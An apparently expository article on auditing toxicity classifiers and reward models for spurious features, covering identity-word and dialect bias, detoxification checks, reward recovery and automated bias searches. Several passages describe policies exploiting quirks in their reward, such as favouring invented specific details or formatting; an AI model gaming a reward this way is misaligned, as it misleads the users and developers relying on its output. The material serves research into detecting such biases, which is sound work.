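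Perspective's scores are easy to misread. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotation scheme let annotators apply the label to comments that were only rude or only likely to make people leave. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, a comment with the same score has about an 11% chance in a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, because the lower base rate reduces the odds from 7:3 to about 1:8.

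Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with migration. Results that depend on Perspective will then be impossible to reproduce. They were already unstable because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. A policy scored with one version before training and a later version afterward could therefore appear less toxic without having changed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference, but researchers can't use them to score a new policy's output.

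No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model behind it may change without notice, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models whose prompts contain a definition of harmful content along with the text to classify. Whoever writes that definition decides what counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

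### Swapping the identity word

In the best-known failure, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in 2018 that their toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." Identity words appeared disproportionately often in the abusive training comments, so the classifier could lower its training loss by treating those words as signs of abuse.

Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring this bias with synthetic sentences. In a template test, the investigator writes a sentence with a gap, fills the gap with different identity words and compares the scores. Each pair of filled sentences is a counterfactual pair. Here is an invented example:

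| Sentence | "straight" | "gay" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| My brother is a ___ man. | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The ___ couple next door bought a dog. | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| I met two ___ teachers at the library. | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| I can't stand ___ people. | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

In the three harmless sentences, "gay" raises the score by 0.32 on average. Including the hostile sentence would lower the average to about 0.26, so the two kinds are better reported separately. The table also shows why accuracy is a poor test of a classifier used as a reward. With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier labels all eight sentences correctly, but a policy in training receives the score itself. If the reward is minus the toxicity score and β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a harmless sentence with "gay", relative to the same sentence with "straight", by exp(−0.32/0.1),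 or about 0.04.

Only one word changes, so that word must have caused the difference. The result applies only to the sentences tested, though, and one word may change a classifier's score less in a long comment than in a six-word sentence. "Straight" has other meanings, which is a reason to use several words for each group. Some templates are unsuitable because the swap changes what the sentence implies about the group.

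Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, inserted first names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and asked 19 language models 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. Eighteen models called people with Black-associated names aggressive more often than people with White-associated names. But the average difference was 1.2 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for only one model after correction for the number of tests. The models also probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

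The bias was reversed on one question, with all 19 models judging people with Arab- and Black-associated names more hireable than people with White-associated names. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models specifically to avoid discrimination in hiring, where a name swap is an obvious test. If so, a model can pass the best-known template test and still have the same bias on other questions.

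### Dialect

African American English has its own grammar, in which "he workin" means "he is working". In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that markers of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on the datasets learned the correlation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Annotators who were told the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels.

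Comparing two groups' tweets gives only a naive difference, since the groups may also write about different things. Törnberg avoided this by writing 20 messages with the same content in both African American English and Standard American English. Eighteen of the 19 models called the African American English version toxic more often, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and all 19 called it angry more often, by 15.3 points. These differences are much larger than those for aggression in the names test. They show that dialect can change how a current language model judges toxicity even when the content stays the same. Each message contained several dialect features, so the experiment does not show which of them the models reacted to, and 20 messages are a small sample.

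*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an older open classifier that is still in use and was trained on Jigsaw's data. On average, it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as text in Standard American English, and its score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. For a reward, the absolute difference between scores matters more than their ratio. For example, an increase from 0.001 to 0.0088 would also be 8.8-fold, but it would barely affect a reward.

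A classifier can also miss abuse in languages that are rare in its training data. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A multilingual policy trained to get low toxicity scores from such a classifier could insult people in Hindi with little penalty.

### Profanity and reclaimed slurs

Whether swearing is a spurious feature depends on what the score is meant to measure. "That's a great fucking idea" is not hateful, but some readers would find it rude, and Perspective's definition of toxicity includes rudeness. Detoxify's documentation warns that the model scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. That is a bias if the developer only wants to prevent hostility.

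HateCheck (Röttger and colleagues, 2021) is a test suite containing hateful and harmless sentences that share the same profanity or slur. According to Sabadin and colleagues, all four of the classifiers first tested on it handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. Their accuracy was about 18% to 40% on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", so an audit that tested only profanity would have missed the problem. Sabadin and colleagues argue that the classifiers had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity.

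Newer systems still have trouble with such contrasts. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual safety models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful sentences from similar harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

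### Checking a detoxified policy

These tests examine only the scorer. To check whether a policy has learned the same spurious patterns, an investigator needs to compare its continuations of the same prompts before and after training. Scoring them with the classifier that supplied the reward is not enough, because training pushes the policy towards text whose toxicity that classifier underrates as well as towards harmless text.

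The first check is to score the language model's outputs from before and after training with a classifier that was not used as the reward. This classifier should be trained on different data, because two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments may both give higher toxicity scores to text containing the word "gay". Classifiers also use different scales, so the useful comparison is between the same classifier's average scores for the two sets of outputs.

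The policy may be avoiding certain subjects even if both classifiers give its text low scores. To check for this, the investigator can count mentions of a group before and after training and have people judge which ones are hostile. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 continuations mentioned gay people before training, 18 of them with hostility, and that 20 of 1,000 do afterward, 2 of them with hostility. Harmless mentions have then fallen from 42 to 18. Counting harmless mentions of other groups as well would help show whether the policy has begun to write less about people in general.

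Fluency needs a separate check for each dialect. The investigator can compute the policy's perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token), on matched passages in two dialects. Higher perplexity means that the policy assigns the text lower probability. If training raises perplexity from 20 to 22 for Standard American English (10%) and from 35 to 49 for African American English (40%), it has harmed the second far more. Asking another language model to rate fluency would be less reliable, since Törnberg's models rated the same message far less professional in African American English.

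Two 2021 papers show why these checks are necessary. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues found that detoxification reduced the quality of models' text most for prompts that were in African American English or mentioned minority groups, and they traced this to spurious correlations in the toxicity data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high scores. If most of those scores are false alarms, further training against the classifier mainly removes harmless text.

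But human ratings depend on the raters. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. People who know the dialect should therefore do the rating. Their sample should include continuations on which the two classifiers disagree, plus a random selection to estimate how common the errors are.

### An experiment with an independent classifier

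Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, used a second classifier to evaluate a detoxified policy. They were testing ways to select training examples and did not study bias. They trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, on 28,087 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. At every training step, the second classifier scored the policy's continuations of 500 other prompts. After training, they scored new continuations with four classifiers, including the reward classifier.

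With standard reinforcement learning, the average toxicity of the final policies was 0.20% as measured by the reward classifier, 0.85% by toxic-bert and 6.98% by the main independent classifier. alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the model card for the independent classifier, describes a model for detecting offensive Danish text, but the prompts were in English. The independent classifier's figure is 35 times the reward classifier's, but it may largely reflect how a Danish model scores English text rather than the policy exploiting its reward.

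The other two classifiers are therefore more informative. Both were trained on English comments from Jigsaw, and both gave the same main result as the Danish one, with the best selection methods reducing toxicity to roughly a tenth of its level under standard training. This makes it unlikely that the methods only exploited a quirk of the reward classifier, but it does not rule out a weakness that all the classifiers share. Hu and colleagues compared the policies by toxicity score, and a policy that had stopped mentioning minorities could also score well on all four classifiers. Mention rates and human ratings of the same continuations would distinguish such a policy from one that had become less toxic.

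### Working back from the policy to the reward

An outside investigator often has the trained policy but not the scorer used to train it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the policy's behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to small language models trained to avoid toxicity.

Their method takes pairs of texts, a non-toxic one that stands for the trained policy and a toxic one that stands for the model before training. It passes each text o through a frozen language model, which turns it into a list of numbers h(o), and learns the weights w and constant b of a simple reward:

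R(o) = w · h(o) + b

Training increases the gap between the rewards for the non-toxic and toxic texts, with a steeper penalty when the toxic text scores higher.

The first test of reward recovery used a hand-written reward. A model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is …" with an adjective, and the reward depended on whether the adjective was on a list of toxic or non-toxic words. After training, 499 of 500 completions used a listed non-toxic adjective. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic completions with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, so it matched the general direction of the true reward better than the details.

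In the main experiment, the recovered rewards classified comments from Jigsaw's data with 84% accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 89% for one with 410 million. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply lower accuracy on the balanced test set, about 75% and 85%. More importantly, the training pairs appear to have been labelled comments, which Joselowitz and colleagues treated as perfect demonstrations, rather than text written by the trained policy. If so, the accuracy shows that the method can learn to recognise toxic comments, but it is only weak evidence that the method can recover a particular policy's reward.

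Accuracy is also the wrong goal for an investigator looking for spurious features, who wants the recovered reward to repeat the original reward model's mistakes, including any bias against an identity word. The larger model's recovered reward matched the original on 72% of the test comments. On another 14.6%, the recovered reward was right and the original was wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues count this as an improvement, but on those comments the recovered reward doesn't reproduce the mistakes the investigator is looking for.

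The rewards differed widely on one comment that told someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ended with an insult. Deleting the insult raised the original reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The smaller model's recovered reward barely moved, from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's rose from −8.74 to −2.27, so that model still rated the harmless version as toxic.

Joselowitz and colleagues' method for inferring a reward from a model's behaviour failed on the smaller model, because training had hardly reduced that model's toxicity and a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour it has not changed. The recovered reward classified every test comment as non-toxic.

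### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when training succeeds, the trained policy does not fully determine the reward. Doubling both the reward and β leads to the same policy, and the formula behind direct preference optimisation recovers the reward from the trained policy and the reference model only up to a constant for each prompt. *IR³* (2026) builds on this relationship by training a separate network to pick out the trained policy's response from among responses by the original model. These ambiguities matter little because they do not change which features the reward favours.

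A more serious ambiguity arises because an investigator sees only a limited sample of text. Suppose every toxic text in the sample contains a slur and no non-toxic text does. A reward that penalises slurs and a reward that penalises hostility would then rank every pair the same way. The two rewards would score a friendly sentence with a reclaimed slur differently, but a detoxified policy may almost never write one.

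Joselowitz and colleagues saved a recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training and found eight that classified comments about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They regard this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their needs, but it is a drawback for an investigator, since at most one of the eight can be the reward that the policy was trained on. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the choice by giving the recovery method examples that earlier recovered rewards handled badly.

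An investigator could run the same template test on all eight recovered rewards. If only some of them penalised the word "gay", the evidence used to recover them would not be enough to show whether the original reward did. Even if all eight gave the same result, the original might differ, since they all came from the same texts and the same frozen model. Anyone with the original classifier can run the template test on it directly.

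## Searching for features without a list of suspects

Regressions and template tests can find only the features that someone thought to include. Revel and colleagues started from 19 labels. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* covers five style features, picked because earlier work or the paper's own experiments had shown that models exploit them. Such lists work well for measuring known problems, but few people would have thought to list the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found.

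A list also determines how finely features are divided. When Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on a broad mixture of prompts, only bold type raised the reward, which a single entry for "formatting" would have hidden.

Researchers can let a language model, a sparse autoencoder or an exhaustive program supply the candidate features instead of starting from a short list of suspects. This creates two problems that a short list mostly avoids. With several hundred candidates, some will look like biases by chance, and the results do not show which features the search never proposed.

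### Proposing, testing and refining candidates

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Their method needs the reward model's scores but no access to its internals. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, ideas for TikTok videos and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and a language model expanded each topic into a set of prompts. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

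A language model then read several scored responses to the same prompt and proposed attributes that might explain the scores. Its instructions did not mention reward models, since it might otherwise have repeated biases it had read about. The researchers also reversed the scores, so the most rewarded responses appeared the worst. This steered the language model towards attributes a reader might dislike. After merging similar proposals, they had about 64 candidates per topic.

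The researchers then tested each candidate by having another language model edit responses to add the attribute. The resulting counterfactual pairs gave the two measures in their definition of a bias, R(A) for the reward model and J(A) for the judge. The search looks for a high R(A) together with a low J(A), because maximising R(A) alone would mostly return good qualities, such as correct answers. It discards the worst candidates on each measure and keeps those on or near the Pareto frontier, where no other candidate has both a higher R(A) and a lower J(A).

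A language model wrote four variations of each of the 16 remaining attributes, and the variations went through the same test. After five rounds, the search had tested 320 attributes per topic and kept ten.

The triple-space bias shows what the variations contribute. It came from the topic of political opinions, where one sampled response happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
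|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that tested each proposal once would have dropped them. This search presumably kept them because the judge rated them so poorly. When Wang and colleagues later tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the spaces raised the reward in most of the conversational ones.

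The researchers also compared five rounds of refinement with three rounds and one round, testing 320 candidates each time. Using five rounds uncovered the most biases and the strongest ones. But the researchers ran each version only once, and they found biases that passed validation in only six topics, so the advantage of refinement is plausible but not well established.

### Hundreds of hypotheses and chance

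About 16 of 320 candidates with no real effect would pass a test at the 5% level. Selection also inflates the estimated effects, because the search keeps the candidates that did best on the particular prompts it used. If every true effect were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.2 points, the largest of 320 independent estimates would average nearly 0.6 points, which would look like a substantial bias.

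Wang and colleagues therefore measured the final candidates again on prompts that the search had not used. The Bonferroni correction then had to cover only the ten or so candidates per topic that reached this stage. Three language models from different companies made the edits this time, because one model's editing patterns might affect the score. To pass, a candidate needed a significantly positive R(A) and a J(A) significantly below one half. The researchers then removed duplicates by hand, along with attributes they did not consider undesirable.

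Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics remained. The researchers tested these on a third set of prompts and required the effect to appear with at least two of the three editing models. They doubled the middle of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01, so the middle p-value itself had to be below about 0.0003. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven could still be real, since a small effect could easily fail such a strict test.

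Statistical tests cannot show whether a confirmed preference is undesirable. One of the 17 candidates is a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Some readers would welcome that advice, and others would find it condescending.

### Features that the samples do not reveal

To estimate how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues added known ones to a reward model's scores. They chose three attributes that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. Responses with the attribute received a fixed bonus, and random noise represented everything else that affects a reward. They then checked whether the language model proposed the right attribute.

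The language model often found the attribute, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the attribute was in the samples mattered more. The model did best when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it, and it often missed attributes that were rare or almost universal.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a share p of responses has the attribute and the language model sees k responses to a prompt, the chance that it sees at least one response of each kind is

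1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attribute appears in half of all responses, a sample of eight has a 99% chance of including both responses that have it and responses that lack it. The chance falls to 34% if the attribute appears in 95% of responses, and to 8% if it appears in 1% or 99%. When all eight responses have the attribute or all eight lack it, their scores contain no information about it.

If a policy displays a feature in nearly every response, the investigator has to add responses from the reference model or from unrelated models. Refining earlier candidates can help find rare attributes. The search found triple spaces only by varying an earlier candidate.

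The recall test had ten trials per setting and covered only the proposal stage. Lists and section headers are also easy for any language model to propose. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias. This conclusion is reasonable for features that vary among the six sampled models, but the search could have missed a feature common to all six. The 13 topics that produced no candidates may therefore still contain biases.

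An exhaustive search doesn't depend on samples, but it works only for very short responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. In one ranking, variants of "love" and "wonder" were near the top and "Hitler" was near the bottom. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently, and they tended to overvalue frequent tokens.

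Several models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people, including "homosexuals" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful text may be responsible, much as toxicity classifiers learn to penalise identity words. The ranking alone cannot confirm this, because "blacks" and "pathologist" both scored −9.25, and training against harmful text is unlikely to explain the score for "pathologist". Such a search covers every one-word answer to a single prompt, but a word's score may change with a different prompt or inside a sentence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reuses the search and combines it with controlled training of reward models.

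### Searching the preference data

An investigator can also search the preference pairs, which requires no reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start by turning each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they subtract one embedding from the other. The result reflects how the responses differ, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning.

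A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. (Researchers more often apply such networks to a model's own activations.) Each feature has a sign: positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the responses. To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 new pairs, and its answers must correlate significantly with the feature's values. Only then does the method use the preference labels, in a separate regression for each feature j:

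P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βⱼ·zⱼ + γ·ℓ)

Here zⱼ is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and βⱼ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the associations they found, in percentage points of win rate:

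| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Anthropic | Is uncertain or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives no opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 |

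Direct answers and structured formatting did well in most datasets, but other preferences conflicted. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. If a developer mixes these datasets, their proportions could therefore determine whether the reward model rewards or penalizes such jokes.

The labels also provide a rough check on how much the search missed. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the 32 features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. On average across the datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 93% of it on LMArena but only 30% on Anthropic's data, where they evidently miss most of what a reward model can learn.

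Another comparison used the autoencoder's ten strongest features from each of five datasets, and ten principles per dataset from Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes principles. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The language model tended to propose general principles, such as answering the question with specifics, and did not report that LMArena's voters favoured unsafe answers.

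The regression controls for length but not for other confounders. The figure of −34 for sustainability probably reflects annotators rejecting digressions, because Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise digressions, but it could also learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

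### Why a pattern in the data may not be in the model

A reward model does not necessarily learn every feature that predicts its training labels. If two features predict the same choices, it may rely on only one, and it may learn little from a feature that appears in just a few pairs. Anyone who finds a pattern in the data therefore still has to test whether the model uses it.

Movva and colleagues ran such a test for refusals on LMArena. They trained a reward model on the original votes, and it chose the correct response in only 8.9% of safety questions from RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on other kinds of questions changed little. The first reward model had therefore learned something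 harmful from those pairs. The experiment does not show whether it had learned to penalise the wording of refusals or to reward the unsafe content that users received instead.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a method built for text classifiers, tests the model in a separate stage. To propose candidate features, GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and writes up to five rules per batch, each as one line of code that returns true or false. Another language model checks that each rule's code matches its description, and the program merges near-duplicates.

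The program then computes an odds ratio for each rule and label. If 60 of 100 texts that satisfy a rule have a certain label, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 30 of 100 texts that don't satisfy the rule have that label, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.43, or about 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the rule and the label.

For MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-4o's 625 proposals yielded 172 distinct rules, or 516 tests across the three labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, here to 5%. It is more lenient than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the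 last position k at which the p-value is no greater than k × 0.05/516, and accepts every result up to that point. The largest p-value accepted was about 0.004, whereas Bonferroni would have required about 0.0001. A rule also had to reach an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on data held out from the first test.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the causal test on ten rules. GPT-4o edited sentence pairs until a rule no longer applied, and another language model checked that the correct label had not changed. They then measured how far the edit moved the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT, an older language model trained on MNLI, responded to nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, responded to six.

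The three rules on which the models differed are the best evidence that a pattern can exist in the data without a model relying on it, because both models received the same edited pairs. One rule, with an odds ratio of 5.4, detects pairs whose first sentence contains a word such as "there" or "is" and whose second contains "no" or "none". Removing this pattern clearly lowered BERT's probability for contradiction but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's.

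The test did not confirm the rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as proof that a strong correlation need not affect a model. This result is less convincing because the test had only 27 pairs and could easily have missed a real effect. Removing the pattern changed the probability by 7.4 percentage points on average, about as much as for several confirmed rules.

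In film reviews, the same procedure found words such as "superb" and "terrible", with odds ratios of about 5. None of the 13 word-based rules tested had a significant causal effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. Another possible reason is that a long review contains many such words, so a classifier can depend on them as a group even if removing a few doesn't change its prediction much.

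### A search with no model to test

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stages on RewardBench 2, treating chosen and rejected responses as the two labels. They used no reward model, so the results describe the benchmark.

The dataset's six subsets differed widely. In the safety subset, refusals of requests for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of being chosen. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. The Ties subset produced 195 significant rules, including one for the names of Harry Potter's school houses, a rule that reflects the topic of particular questions.

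The run cannot support Ravuru and Srivastava's description of these results as recovering known reward-model biases. In the subset that tests whether responses stay on topic, those over 300 words were more often the rejected ones (odds ratio 6.4). A reward model that favours long answers would do badly on this subset, and one that penalises length could score well without measuring relevance. The length rule is therefore better evidence of a possible shortcut in the benchmark than of a bias in any reward model.

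None of the 95 candidate rules survived in the subset on following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that either there was no surface pattern to find or their rules could not express one. The second is a serious possibility because whether a response obeys an instruction depends on what the prompt asked for, and for this benchmark the instructions to GPT-4o left out the category of rules that compare two texts.

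### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to name candidate features directly. Given a prompt and two responses, this explainer lists differences that might explain why one received a higher reward. It first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes explanations for 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each one by adding the named feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to favour successful explanations over failed ones.

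On 300 new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer's size. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of suggestions would pass both tests, so the fixed list did no better than chance on this measure.

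He and colleagues looked for biases in 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice, and GPT-5.5 combined them into six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, widening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. These are better treated as hypotheses, because the human choice serves as the judge here and a single person may have chosen carelessly, and because 50 pairs is a small sample.

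He and colleagues then trained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected response displayed one of the six biases. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounts for at most 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

### What each search needs and what it finds

The methods answer different questions, and their costs depend mostly on how many edits and judgements they require:

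| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Guard against chance | What a result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reward scores and a judge | Calls to the judge | New prompts, Bonferroni, three editing models | The reward model, on one topic |
| Movva and colleagues | Labelled preference pairs | Up to 48,000 short judgements per dataset to check descriptions | Checked descriptions, significance tests | The annotators' choices |
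| Ravuru and Srivastava | Labelled texts, plus a classifier for the causal test | About $10 in fees for MNLI, mostly for edits | Benjamini-Hochberg, held-out data | The data, then the classifier |
| He and colleagues | Reward scores, plus human choices to find biases | About 3.5 hours on one GPU, plus edits | Two edits in opposite directions | The reward model, on one pair |
| Christian and colleagues | Reward scores | Up to 256,000 scores per prompt | Every token scored | The reward model, on one prompt |

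None of these methods examines a policy trained on the reward. A developer about to collect more preference data would learn most from Movva and colleagues' method, because it can show how responses differ before anyone pays for labels. For a finished reward model, Wang and colleagues' method protects best against false positives, but the cost of the judge limited them to one family of reward models.

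A statistically sound result may still describe a bias too narrowly. On the topic of made-up events, Wang and colleagues' search found that the reward model favoured a short quotation from a named official. They suspected a broader preference, which they described by hand as one for specific, invented details that are not obviously false. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the altered version only 16% of the time. A developer who removed only invented quotations would have left most of this bias in place.

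Edits can also mislead by changing more than the description mentions. In an example from He and colleagues, the original response was a muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?" To test whether the reward model favours answers that begin directly, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose by 2.7 points. The original had never stated this clearly, so the edit improved the content as well as the order. In the opposite test, the editing model moved a clear answer from the beginning to the end, and the reward fell by only 1.3 points.

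A similar doubt affects some of the biases that Wang and colleagues list. In all three of their published examples of invented quotations, the original response was a single sentence declining to confirm or provide the information. Adding a quotation may raise the reward, or adding anything to so short an answer may raise it. An investigator could test this by adding to each original response a true but uninformative sentence as long as the quotation. If this raised the reward as much as the quotation did, "invented quotation" would be the wrong name for the bias.

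## Rewriting responses to measure a feature's effect on the score

Counterfactual pairs are easy to make for punctuation because a program can swap it. For politeness, length or vagueness, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the response, and the model tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting for these side effects by rewriting every response twice.

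### Three versions of the treatment effect

Suppose every response y could exist in two versions, y(1) with the feature and y(0) without it, that are identical in all other respects. The average treatment effect is

ATE = average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))

over all the responses in the sample. Only one version of each response exists, so the investigator has to create the other.

The average over responses that already have the feature is the effect on the treated (ATT), a name from medical trials. The average over those that lack it is the effect on the untreated (ATU). If n₁ responses have the feature and n₀ lack it, then

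ATE = (n₁ · ATT + n₀ · ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

A feature's average effect on the score can differ a lot between responses that have it (the ATT) and responses that lack it (the ATU). Suppose a scorer adds 0.3 points for exclamation marks in casual replies and subtracts 0.1 in formal ones. Of 100 responses with marks, 80 are casual, and of 100 without marks, 20 are casual. The ATT is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22, the ATU is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, and the average over all 200 responses (the ATE) is 0.10. A developer who wants to know whether training will push a policy to add exclamation marks should look at the ATU on the reference model's responses, since it measures the effect on the responses that would gain them.

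"Identical in all other respects" is also ambiguous. Adding a missing step to a recipe makes it longer. Under Reber and colleagues' definition, the ideal rewrite would have the extra step but the same length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* defines the ideal counterfactual as one where changing an attribute may alter others as a consequence, so the extra length would be part of the effect. It calls producing such ideal texts intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations.

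### Why an edit changes more than one feature

Any edit combines the intended change with a particular choice of words, and a model may react to the words. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) measured this effect in language models that answer questions. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question instead, without changing the gender, changed the answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

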